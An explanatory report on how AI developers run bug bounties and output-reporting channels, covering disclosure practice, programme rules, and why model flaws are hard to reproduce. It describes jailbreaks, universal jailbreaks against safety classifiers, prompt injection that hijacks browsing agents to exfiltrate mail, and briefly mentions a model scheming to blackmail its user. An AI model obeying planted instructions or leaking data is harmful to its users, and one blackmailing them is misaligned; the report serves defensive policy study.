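# Bug bounties and output-reporting channels for deployed AI models: how they work and what they catch

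## How a software flaw is reported, and the channels AI developers have built

Companies test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, before releasing them, but they miss some flaws. People outside the company find some of these. A few are researchers who look for weaknesses, sometimes for money, and many more are ordinary users who get a bad answer and want to complain. AI developers have built channels for both groups. A bug bounty pays people who report defects under published rules, and an output-reporting channel (a button beside a response, or a web form) lets people complain about something a model has produced.

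AI developers borrowed the idea of bounties from software security, along with much of the procedure and vocabulary. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) trace organised vulnerability reporting back about thirty years. One ordinary case shows how it works.

### One vulnerability, from report to publication

curl is a free program and code library that a great deal of other software uses to move data over the internet. When such a program opens an encrypted connection, it should check the server's certificate, a signed file that proves the server's identity. According to curl's *CVE-2025-4947* (2025), the project's public advisory, curl skipped this check under a particular combination of circumstances: the connection used a newer protocol called QUIC, the copy of curl relied on an encryption library called wolfSSL, and the address was a numerical IP address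 instead of a name. An impostor could then pose as the server and curl would not notice.

*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines a vulnerability as a condition or behaviour that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy.

Hiroki Kurosawa, who reported the problem, could have posted it on social media, but that would have alerted attackers as well as users before there was a fix to install. The usual alternative is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and the details come out after the vendor has had time to fix the flaw. The secrecy is supposed to be short. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain issued joint guidance, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability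 Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). They warn that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the same flaw independently. They also advise vendors against non-disclosure agreements and against silent fixes, which customers are much less likely to install.

Kurosawa's report reached curl on 17 May 2025. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), a blog post by the project's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes how curl handled reports that year. Each report arrived through a private page that only the reporter and a security team of seven maintainers could see, and someone usually answered within the hour. The team then triaged the report, which meant checking it, reproducing the problem, ranking it and sending it to the right place. Most reports went no further because they described no real security problem. Others described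 ordinary bugs, which the team moved to the public bug tracker.

When the team accepted a report, they and the reporter agreed on a severity (low, medium, high or critical) and wrote a first patch. They rated Kurosawa's report medium. For low and medium problems, the maintainers added the fix to curl's public code without mentioning security, which allowed days or weeks of testing without revealing the flaw. They held back fixes for high and critical problems until about 48 hours before a release.

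On 20 May the team gave advance notice to a private mailing list for makers of open-source operating systems. On 28 May it released curl 8.14.0 with the fix and published the advisory, which credited Kurosawa by name, listed the affected versions and stated that the team knew of no active exploitation. Eleven days is quick, partly because the report arrived shortly before a scheduled release. curl came out every eight weeks, so a report sent just after a release might have waited that long.

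After the team had closed a report and made it public, the finder could claim a reward from a separate fund, the Internet Bug Bounty. OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists an award of $2,540 in its entry *CURL-CVE-2025-4947* (2025).

curl would handle the same report differently today. It no longer pays for reports, and its maintainers ask people to file low- and medium-severity problems publicly from the start. The older process is still close to what the government agencies recommend to vendors.

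### The identifier and the score

CVE-2025-4947 identifies an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities that the MITRE Corporation manages in the United States. MITRE lets other organisations, including curl, issue identifiers for vulnerabilities within their own remit. A copy of the record, Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-4947* (2025), shows that curl reserved the number on 19 May, two days after receiving the report and nine days before the record became public.

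A CVE identifier lets people who have never spoken to each other be certain they mean the same defect, though it doesn't indicate how severe the defect is. Two companies that distribute curl in their own operating systems used one this way. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-4947* states that no supported Red Hat version is affected because the company does not ship wolfSSL, and Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-4947* (2025) gives much the same reason for the same answer. An administrator of either system can look up that one number and see that no action is needed.

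Severity is the business of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale that runs to 10. An organisation with hundreds of patches to install needs some way of deciding which go first, and a shared number is a rough but convenient one. The scorer answers eight multiple-choice questions, and a formula turns the answers into a score. For the curl problem the answers, which CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-4947* (2025) reproduces, run as follows:

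- An attacker can strike over a network, with little difficulty, without an account on the target and without any action by a user. These answers produce an exploitability value of 3.9.
- A successful attack causes a limited loss of confidentiality and of integrity (data may leak or change), no loss of availability, and no damage beyond the vulnerable component. These produce an impact value of 2.5.

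The two values add up to slightly more than 6.4, and the formula always rounds up, so the score is 6.5, or "medium". *GitLab fixed a critical zero-click account hijacking flaw* (Paganini, 2024) reports a more serious password-reset flaw in GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code. It let an attacker take over an account without the owner doing anything, and it scored 10.

curl's maintainers did not supply the 6.5. They refuse to issue CVSS scores and call the system broken, because in their view it often misses factors that matter. The complaint has some force even here, where the two ratings agree. None of the eight answers reflects how many people run curl with wolfSSL and QUIC, whereas curl includes the necessary build configuration among the things its team weighs. A CVSS score is best read as an opinion in a standard format.

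### Bounties, platforms and legal protection

A disclosure programme is a vendor's published channel and rules for receiving reports. CISA and its partners treat payment as optional, something to consider alongside public thanks. A programme that pays is called a bug bounty. The money gives people a reason to look for flaws in a product and report them to the vendor.

Many vendors hire a bounty platform to run all or part of this process. The two that recur among AI developers are HackerOne and Bugcrowd. A platform provides the form, the private thread between reporter and vendor, and a place to record reward decisions; it may also supply staff for the first round of triage. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, a page of its staff handbook, instructs employees to copy the reproduction steps written by HackerOne's triager into GitLab's own tracking system, so that the engineers fixing the problem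 have instructions they can follow. curl used HackerOne more sparingly, as a private mailbox, and its own maintainers assessed the reports. The vendor sets the rules for what counts as a flaw and how much it is worth, although a triager who applies those rules every day has considerable practical influence.

Probing a company's systems without permission may violate anti-hacking laws, even when the intent is good. In the United States, these are chiefly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Vendors therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and within the rules. Under CISA's sample wording, the vendor treats such research as authorised and "will not recommend or pursue legal action related to your research". The vendor cannot bind third parties, so it promises only to make the authorisation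 known if one of them sues. For AI products, a useful promise must also protect researchers from account bans, because a researcher testing a safeguard types much the same things as someone trying to misuse the model.

### Terms for language models

A developer trains a language model to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon, and often adds a classifier, a separate, smaller model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce what these safeguards are meant to block. Many jailbreaks work for one question and fail on the next, but a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of blocked requests. Universal jailbreaks worry developers more because anyone who has one can keep using it to get answers to new questions. Developers need a test for what counts as a wide range. OpenAI's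 *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) required a single prompt that obtained answers to all ten of a set of biological and chemical safety questions, from a fresh conversation and without triggering moderation. Ten questions cover only a sample of what developers want to block, so the same prompt might get a different result on a different list.

In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker, whereas prompt injection is an attack on the user by a third party. The third party plants instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and the model reads them during a task and follows them against the user's interest. The danger is greater with agents, which are products that browse, send messages or operate other software for the user, because a hijacked agent can leak private information or take a harmful action.

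The word "vulnerability" is too narrow for language models, because much that goes wrong with them involves no attacker. The CVE programme's definition, as Cattell and colleagues quote it, requires a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model that gives systematically worse answers about one group of people does not obviously qualify. Cattell and colleagues proposed the wider term "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the design. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of reporting systems, instead defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The discussion below uses this second definition, which is easier to apply because outsiders seldom know a designer's full intent.

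A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and an incident is a real event in which a system caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. If an email assistant obeys instructions hidden in incoming messages, it has a flaw that is also a vulnerability from the day the product ships. An incident occurs when someone's correspondence leaks as a result. As far as the curl maintainers knew on the day they published the problem, it had not led to an incident.

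### The five channels

Developers use more than one channel for these problems. OpenAI (2026), for example, runs a safety bounty alongside its security bounty, for abuse and safety risks that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability, and its staff may move reports between the two. Longpre and Zhu's group compared 12 reporting systems. AI developers ran four of them and accepted reports only about their own products, while outside bodies ran the other eight and accepted reports about any system. Including the invited challenges, there are now five kinds of channel.

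| Channel | Who uses it, and what for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Security bounty | Security researchers report conventional vulnerabilities in a developer's software, accounts and infrastructure, for pay. | OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty, on Bugcrowd |
| Safety bounty | Researchers report harmful behaviour or abuse of an AI product that need not be a conventional vulnerability, also for pay. | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, on Bugcrowd |
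| Invited challenge | Participants whom the developer has accepted try to defeat a named safeguard on a fixed set of questions, for a prize. | OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program |
| Output report | Users complain about a particular response, by a button or a form, without payment. | OpenAI's "Report Content" form |
| Outside register or coordinator | Anyone can have a flaw or incident put on record, or get help in reaching the vendors it concerns. | AI Incident Database (register); CERT/CC (coordinator) |

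The last row combines two different services. An incident register is a database of AI flaws or incidents that a body other than the developer keeps for people who want to study or count them. A coordinator passes a report to the vendors and helps them agree on a publication date, which is useful when one flaw affects several companies' products.

The paid channels are all recent. In April 2023 OpenAI opened a security bounty for the infrastructure around its models, and Pringle (2023) described in Fortune its set payments for each vulnerability reported. In August 2024 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, started a bounty for universal jailbreaks, which made a model's own safeguards a paid target. On 25 August 2025 OpenAI opened applications for its challenge on GPT-5 and biological and chemical risks. It opened its public bounty for safety issues on 25 March 2026 and left jailbreaks to private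 campaigns. One of those, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), opened on 23 April. On 9 July OpenAI (2026) announced that it was turning that challenge into an ongoing private programme covering its frontier models from GPT-5.6 onward.

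## What the published programme rules pay for and what they exclude

Public bounties for AI products mostly pay for what a product does to somebody, such as leaking their mail, and seldom for what it writes. Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program, which opened in October 2025, is the clearest example. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended). Yet Google will pay up to $15,000 for an attack that extracts sensitive data from one of its main products, and prompt injection is an obvious way to do that. The two rules are compatible because Google pays for the consequence of an attack rather than the technique. A hidden instruction that makes Gemini, Google's assistant, write a poem earns nothing, but if the same instruction makes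 Gemini send a private document to a stranger, the researcher can report a data leak.

Google asks people to report content problems through the feedback function inside each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that this function records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. That is a good reason to prefer reports sent this way, but it doesn't explain why Google doesn't pay for them.

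OpenAI's and Anthropic's security bounties cover infrastructure and code. OpenAI asks people to send jailbreaks and bad answers to a web form instead, and Anthropic's rules of May 2026 direct them to an email address. Separate programmes pay for flaws in the models' behaviour. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the top reward in OpenAI's public safety bounty at $7,500. The private programmes pay more. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, and OpenAI offers $50,000. Anthropic has also opened a programme for jailbreaks that unlock hacking help from its model Claude Fable 5. Quartz (2026) reported the plan around the start of July.

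The table sets out the main terms as of October 2026, except where it gives another date.

| Programme | In scope | Excluded | Top reward | Who may take part | What participants may disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Conventional vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems | Jailbreaks, harmful or false answers, code that runs inside the product's sandbox | $20,000 (November 2025) | Researchers, through Bugcrowd | Details once OpenAI authorises it, with a target of 90 days |
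| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents, harmful agent actions, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks, and policy bypasses without demonstrable harm | $7,500 | Researchers, who apply through Bugcrowd | As for the security bounty |
| OpenAI bio bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a fixed biology challenge, now on GPT-5.6 | Anything else | $50,000 | Accepted applicants with a ChatGPT account | Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement |
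| Anthropic model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks that draw out detailed information on biological threats | Narrow jailbreaks, conventional vulnerabilities | $35,000 | Accepted applicants, through HackerOne | Only that the programme exists and that they belong to it |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks that unlock blocked cyber uses of Claude Fable 5 | Getting the model to reveal its system prompt (its standing instructions) | None given at launch | Security researchers, through HackerOne | No terms given at launch |
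| Google AI programme (SecurityWeek) | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information, steal model parameters or persistently deny service | Prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as such | $20,000 before any bonus | Outside researchers | Google's general bounty policy allows publication after reasonable notice |

Google pays $20,000 for an attack that modifies a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as Search or the Gemini apps. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* gives a higher maximum, presumably because that figure includes bonuses.

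Anthropic's cyber programme is unusual because the company has published a detailed list of what its classifiers should block. They should block all requests for help with ransomware or with sabotaging power and water systems. For now, they should also block most of what professional testers do, including exploit development and bug-bounty work itself, because they cannot determine who has permission to attack a system. Anthropic does not aim to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models can already find, so a jailbreak that yields only those is of little interest. Researchers can work out most of this before starting, whereas in the biology programmes only accepted participants see the questions.

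Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, runs a bounty called 0DIN that pays for flaws found in other companies' models. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists rewards of $500 to $1,000 for jailbreaks, which the public programmes of Google and OpenAI exclude. The eligible models include GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark, Amazon's Nova and xAI's Grok 4.2. For the Claude models, 0DIN does not accept jailbreaks that produce information about illicit drugs, and for Grok it also excludes copyright violations. Its highest reward for model flaws, $15,000, is for extracting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. 0DIN also pays up to $15,000 for flaws that let an attacker run unauthorised commands through an AI application such as OpenAI's Atlas browser or the code editor Cursor.

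Other developers have offered less for flaws in model behaviour. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven companies in July 2025, Meta limited its bounties to privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data. The institute listed no bounty for xAI or for the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu. This comparison is over a year old, and the programmes may have changed. Microsoft pays for reports of at least some attacks on its AI products. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that GitHub, which Microsoft owns, paid $500 for a prompt injection that could steal secrets through its Copilot agent.

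### The tests a report has to pass

OpenAI's safety bounty covers agent hijacking only if the attacker's text takes control of the victim's agent reliably, which OpenAI defines as at least 50% of the time. This threshold is easy to apply but excludes some dangerous attacks. A planted web page that succeeds one time in ten doesn't qualify, yet if a thousand people's agents read it, about a hundred will do what the attacker wants. The rule makes more sense for triagers, who have to repeat the attack. If an attack usually fails anyway, a few failures after a fix are weak evidence that the fix worked.

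OpenAI may also apply the rule less strictly in practice. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes further programme wording under which OpenAI accepts partial or probabilistic exploits if the impact is high and the researcher shows that the result was not a fluke. It is unclear how OpenAI's triagers reconcile this with the 50% figure.

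A second test is harm. OpenAI's rules name some agent behaviour as in scope, including prohibited actions on OpenAI's own website at scale. For any other harmful action by an agent, a report must show "plausible and material harm". An agent that a stranger can make empty a customer's shopping account would clearly meet this standard, while one that books a table for the wrong evening probably would not. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI problems before the current programme, applied a similar standard. They included inputs that caused a model to misclassify something if an attacker could reliably use them against a security control, and excluded those without a compelling attack scenario or a feasible path to harm.

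OpenAI will consider flaws beyond its listed categories case by case, if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This means OpenAI's staff must be able to make a specific fix, such as adding a confirmation step before an agent sends an email. A chatbot's tendency to agree with a distressed user's worst ideas could hurt more people than a missing confirmation step, but it fits the rule badly because it comes from training and shows up in many different conversations. SecurityWeek adds that a report must recommend clear steps or mitigations to be eligible for the full $7,500, so the researcher has to do some of the diagnosis.

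Testing must not harm other people either. OpenAI's rules limit researchers to their own accounts unless OpenAI permits otherwise. If a flaw exposes someone else's data, they must stop, report it immediately and delete their copies. Anthropic has a similar rule for its security bounty. It also requires researchers to register with a HackerOne email address and label their web requests with their HackerOne name, which lets its staff distinguish testing from an attack. For tests involving the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data, OpenAI also requires researchers to follow the outside service's terms.

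Finally, OpenAI's safety bounty excludes trivial content, such as rude language or information that anyone could find through a search engine. A jailbreak that returns easily found information gives an attacker almost nothing new. OpenAI's examples are easy cases, but a jailbreak's value can be hard to judge when the model collects and explains scattered facts that would take a person weeks to assemble.

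### Where three sample reports would go

Suppose a researcher hides instructions in a web page she controls and points a browsing agent at it. The agent follows the instructions and copies messages from her test mailbox to an outside address. OpenAI's safety bounty covers this as prompt injection with data exfiltration (the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system). If she runs the attack 20 times, at least 10 runs must leak data for the report to qualify. If the cause is a broken permission check that exposes data the user isn't allowed to see, the report belongs in the security bounty, and OpenAI's staff can move it there. Google would treat the same result as sensitive data exfiltration and pay up to $15,000 for products in its flagship and standard tiers and up to $10,000 for others.

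Her route at Anthropic is less certain. The security bounty excludes problems with the model's content and responses, and an agent obeying hidden text is arguably just a bad response. But the damage occurs through the product's access to her mail, which looks like a security matter. The Next Web reports that Anthropic paid $100 for a similar finding, a prompt injection against its code-review tool.

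The second report comes from a user whose chatbot has insulted him. None of these developers' bounties will pay for it, but he can complain to OpenAI through its form for model behaviour or to Google through the product's feedback function. If an attacker had caused the insult by tampering with the user's saved settings or memory, Google could pay for a report of the tampering, with the insult as evidence, because its programme covers persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment.

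The third is a prompt that gets past a biology safeguard on some questions and fails on others. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes it because it is a jailbreak. The private bio programme might take it if the finder has applied, been accepted and signed the non-disclosure agreement. The $50,000 is for a universal jailbreak that defeats the whole challenge, but OpenAI may make smaller, discretionary awards for partial wins. The 2025 round on GPT-5 also had a fixed second prize of $10,000 for the first team to answer all ten questions with several prompts instead of one, but the 2026 round on GPT-5.5 did not. Anthropic pays more for more detailed and accurate answers, though it too wants techniques that work across a wide range of questions.

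Someone outside these programmes who finds a bypass can send the prompt to OpenAI's form or Anthropic's email address, neither of which promises payment, or to 0DIN, which might pay $500 to $1,000. The finder also cannot tell how partial the bypass is without having seen the questions. So two people with the same prompt could receive very different rewards, depending on whether a company had accepted them beforehand.

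### How OpenAI came to pay for jailbreaks

When OpenAI announced its first bounty in April 2023, it asked for vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws in its systems. The rules excluded the content of prompts and responses unless it had a verifiable effect on security. OpenAI's reason, as quoted by TechTarget, was that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs". The company said fixing them often took substantial research, so it wanted those reports to go to its researchers through a separate form.

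That passage was still in the security bounty's rules in November 2025, under a warning in capitals not to skim over it. OpenAI made one exception, offering rewards in very limited cases for academic research on model safety or on the disclosure of weights and training data. But by then it was already paying for jailbreaks through challenges for invited participants. The top prize in its GPT-5 challenge of August 2025 was $25,000. The following spring, OpenAI offered the same sum in a GPT-5.5 challenge, which used five biology questions and limited testing to the desktop version of its coding tool Codex.

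When the company made the programme permanent in July 2026, it doubled the reward to $50,000 and began accepting applications on a rolling basis. The increase also applied to GPT-5.5, although testing of that model was due to end on 27 July. The public safety bounty still excluded jailbreaks.

This changes OpenAI's practice, but its 2023 objection that safety problems are not discrete still mostly applies. The bio programme makes one such problem discrete by fixing the model and the questions, so that a prompt either clears the challenge or doesn't. The public bounty similarly asks for discrete remediation steps. OpenAI now pays for reports of safety problems that it can treat as discrete bugs. It still excludes jailbreaks in general, as it did in 2023, because they have no fixed list of questions and often no single repair.

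When Anthropic opened its 2024 round, it was already running an invite-only bounty for safety problems in its public models. The 2024 round offered up to $15,000 for defeating a safeguard Anthropic had not yet released. In May 2025 Anthropic raised the maximum to $25,000 for a test of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations according to written principles about permitted and forbidden content. The current programme pays up to $35,000, has no end date and covers the classifiers protecting live products. Anthropic also wants to learn whether its monitoring detects the attacks, and it hopes people will report jailbreaks already circulating in public.

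### The case for vetting and secrecy

Both companies' biology programmes accept people by application and require them to sign non-disclosure agreements. The joint guidance from CISA and its partners advises vendors against such agreements, so the companies need a reason for departing from it.

A winning entry consists of a working bypass and detailed answers to questions about biological weapons. The best reason to keep this material confidential is that the answers could help someone build a weapon, and even the list of questions would reveal what the developer considers most dangerous. Because the programme asks people to extract hazardous information, a developer will also want some idea of who they are before inviting them.

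Jailbreaks can also be slow to fix. If the fix takes months of retraining, a 90-day publication target could expire while the bypass still works, and anyone who reads the jailbreak text can paste it into the same product. Anthropic's draft scale for ranking cyber jailbreaks reflects this concern by giving a lower score on one axis to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. One of the usual arguments for publication, that administrators need to know when to update their software, also has less force for a hosted model, because the developer can change the product for everybody at once.

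These arguments justify secrecy about hazardous answers and unpatched bypasses, but they do not obviously justify the terms that participants accept. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants need express consent to disclose a jailbreak, even after the company has resolved it, and may not reveal details of the classifiers or information about the models they tested. But Anthropic may use and publish the data they submit indefinitely. The confidentiality terms in OpenAI's agreement for the GPT-5.5 round covered all prompts, responses, findings and communications. Both companies are more open about conventional vulnerabilities. Anthropic states in its security rules that it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

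### What critics object to

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post by one writer who supports bounties in principle, is the most detailed criticism of the programmes as a group. It proposes that developers pay for almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm and that a user could not reasonably have avoided. This would include at least prompt injections, meaningful help with weapons or cyberattacks, and harmful scheming by the model, such as trying to blackmail its user. The post also objects to the 50% threshold, arguing that a terrorist group needs a jailbreak to work only once.

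That last argument applies a rule from one programme to another. OpenAI's 50% rule covers third-party prompt injection, while the search for weapons information belongs to the bio challenge, whose rules set no such percentage. The point about rare successes still holds for planted web pages. Paying for nearly every serious flaw would also create problems, because somebody has to assess each submission and a broad promise to reward "harm" would attract many weak claims. The post suggests using a language model to grade reports, which might reduce the labour, but the model would then have to settle disputes about payment, and applicants would have a strong incentive to fool it.

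The post also complains that OpenAI does not publish which reports it has accepted and rejected, or why, and this complaint is harder to answer. OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded six vulnerabilities when the post appeared. The writer thinks this is most likely because the products are already fairly robust, but also considers that too few people may know about the programme, or that OpenAI may reject valid reports to save money. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without more information about those decisions. The post recommends releasing examples of accepted and rejected reports, with dangerous details removed. These examples would also help researchers judge whether an idea is worth a week of work.

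Secrecy also makes the results of the invited challenges hard to check. A participant who believes that a company has wrongly rejected her universal jailbreak cannot publish the prompt to prove her case. Independent researchers cannot check a company's claim that a safeguard withstood the challenge without the questions, the attempts and the grading rubric. A developer could ease this problem by giving the records to an outside auditor under the same confidentiality terms, but the published rules for the biology programmes do not provide for one.

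The case for keeping findings private is weaker outside the biology programmes. In the prompt-injection cases that The Next Web describes, Anthropic, Google and GitHub paid the researcher, Aonan Guan, but published no advisories and assigned no CVE identifiers. The affected tools ran inside customers' software projects, so the vendors could not fix them all by repairing one central copy, and people using older versions had no notice of the risk.

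Under Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company will automatically publish reports to its main bounty programme that arrive on or after 1 December 2026 and earn at least $10,000. It will wait at least 30 days after a fix before publishing, and will let researchers stay anonymous and propose edits. Reports from special events, which may involve unreleased products, are exempt. It is unclear whether the policy covers the AI programme. If it does, the public would still not see rejected reports or those that earn less than $10,000.

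### Legal protection for people who test models

A bounty's rules protect only the testing they authorise, which leaves it unclear whether much AI research is protected. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, argues that this "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). The term "security research" plainly covers probing a login page, but it less clearly covers asking a chatbot thousands of questions to find out whether it treats ethnic groups differently.

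Companies could remove the doubt by promising protection themselves, but few had done so by early 2025. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, found that no major developer of general-purpose models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. Company policies often discouraged such evaluation. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a presentation published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes researchers' fears besides prosecution, including losing their accounts and hurting their chances of a job at the company concerned. Companies give explicit permission through access programmes whose members they choose, so they also influence who studies their products. The presentation proposes a voluntary commitment to protect a clearly defined category of good-faith research.

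HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard commitment of this kind on 20 January. A company that adopts its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor agrees to treat such research as authorised and to refrain from legal action. It also grants limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and supports researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. Adoption is voluntary and covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but names no company that had adopted the terms.

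The developers' promises of legal protection differ. OpenAI's security bounty does not pay for research on model issues, but its safe harbour covers that research if the researcher follows the policy. In its security rules, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research into vulnerabilities, and it alone decides what counts as good faith. The same rules exclude jailbreaks from the programme, so a researcher who emails one to the address Anthropic provides cannot be sure that the promise covers her. The promise also does not mention account suspensions. Participants in Anthropic's model safety bounty are better placed because the company gives them free access, for authorised testing, to a version of its latest model with the live classifiers in place.

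## Why model flaws are harder to reproduce, score and fix than software bugs

OpenAI first excluded model behaviour from its bounty on the grounds that safety problems are not discrete bugs. The curl flaw was a discrete bug: anyone with the affected build could reproduce it by connecting to a server with a bad certificate, which curl would accept. The maintainers could identify a check the program was supposed to make, and the fix restored that check. A flaw in a language model can be hard to reproduce, violate no clearly defined requirement and have no specific fix. But many software bugs have some of these problems too, and security teams have decades of practice handling them.

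### Attacks that work only some of the time

Vendors triaging a software bug expect the steps in the report to give them the same result the finder got. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal on one try and a full answer on the next. Cattell and colleagues argue that machine-learning models often have no distinct exploited and non-exploited states, and that a report about a model has to meet some statistical threshold. A finder therefore has to test more than once to show how often the problem occurs.

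A hidden instruction in a web page that hijacks a browsing agent on 30% of visits would fail OpenAI's 50% rule. But if the visits are independent, an attacker who gets ten people's agents to open the page once each has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of hijacking at least one.

The rule is also hard to apply near the threshold. An attack that works exactly half the time qualifies, but a triager who runs it ten times would see fewer than five successes, a failing result, about 38% of the time. The opposite mistake is less common. An attack with a true success rate of 30% would succeed five or more times in ten about 15% of the time.

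More runs fix only one of these mistakes. With a hundred runs, the 30% attack has almost no chance of passing, but the 50% attack now falls short about 46% of the time, because an exactly even split, which counts as a pass, becomes less likely with more runs. Triagers therefore need a policy for borderline reports, such as accepting any report whose results are consistent with a rate of 50%.

Confirming a fix takes even more work. If an attack used to succeed 30% of the time, ten failed attempts in a row are decent evidence that something has changed. To be 95% confident that the rate is now below 1%, a tester needs about 300 in a row.

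These figures assume that tries are independent and succeed at a fixed rate, which is a simplification. A classifier may block the same text every time, so repeating it gains nothing, while an attacker who rewords the text after each failure may do better than the figures suggest. Published rates also depend on how many tries the tester allows. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports prompt-injection results from Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI safety. Attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and the worst performer, an open model from Nvidia, 94.3% of the time. If the second figure also allows 15 attacks, and if they were independent, a success rate of 17% per attack would produce it. A model could therefore rank last even if no single attack met OpenAI's threshold.

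Software has intermittent bugs too. A race condition, for example, appears only when two operations run in a particular order. An attacker can repeat the attempt until it works, so a sensible security team doesn't dismiss a report just because most attempts fail. But the team's engineers can read the code, find the cause and show that they have removed it. Cattell and colleagues point out that no comparable causal explanation is available for a model's outputs.

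Most consumer models run on the vendor's servers, so users can't see which version they are using, and nobody outside the vendor can reproduce a problem after the model has changed. The same is true of other hosted services, such as webmail, and Cattell and colleagues note that CVE identifiers for hosted software are rare.

### Deciding what counts as a flaw

No one at curl had to debate whether the program should check certificates. People who handle software bugs usually assume there is a policy for what a program should do, even if nobody has written it down. That assumption sometimes fails, and vendors have long answered unwelcome reports by saying that the product works as designed. Such disputes can arise much more easily with language models, because people use them for almost anything and expect them to make some mistakes.

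Cattell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one junk email is of little use to the vendor, and even thousands of missed emails may lead only to an update of the training data. A report that describes an easy way to get any email past the filter, however, is valuable. Developers would find some other outputs unacceptable even once, so someone has to decide, case by case, how much a single failure matters.

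Coordinated flaw disclosure, a proposed solution, would give the reporter and the vendor a written standard to cite in a dispute. It extends the model card, a document in which a developer describes a model and its intended uses. The extended card would state the model's intent and scope, along with its known limitations. Intent covers the model's purpose, audience and expected performance, while scope covers the inputs, outputs and uses the developer considers valid. The proposal defines a flaw in terms of the stated intent and scope.

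Suppose a developer states that its model treats demographic groups equally, and an independent auditor confirms this for the groups it examined. A user later shows that the model is biased against another group. The user's report doesn't clearly fit the CVE definition, but under coordinated flaw disclosure the user can cite the developer's claim. The developer can then correct the model, people who rely on it can change how they use it, and the auditor can include that group next time.

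The developer writes the card and could define the scope so narrowly, or list so many limitations, that hardly anything would count as a flaw. Cattell and colleagues propose two safeguards that would help, a procedure for extending the scope to common uses that the developer did not foresee and an independent panel to rule on disputes. They also propose automated checks that would make reports easier to submit and reproduce, and a catalogue, Common Flaws and Exposures, to do for flaws what CVE does for vulnerabilities.

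Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that a report of bias may itself rest on a skewed sample of outputs, and that a vendor may reject a sound report on statistical grounds that no outsider can check. The panel might settle such a dispute if it could see the vendor's data, but without that access it would know little more than the person who complained.

The CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities has covered machine-learning flaws poorly. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues could name only two CVE entries for such flaws. One involved Proofpoint's spam filter, whose scores let an attacker build a copy of the model to practise on. The other was a way to run unauthorised code through a language-model application. When researchers found a way past Cylance's malware detector, CERT published a notice, but the flaw received no CVE identifier.

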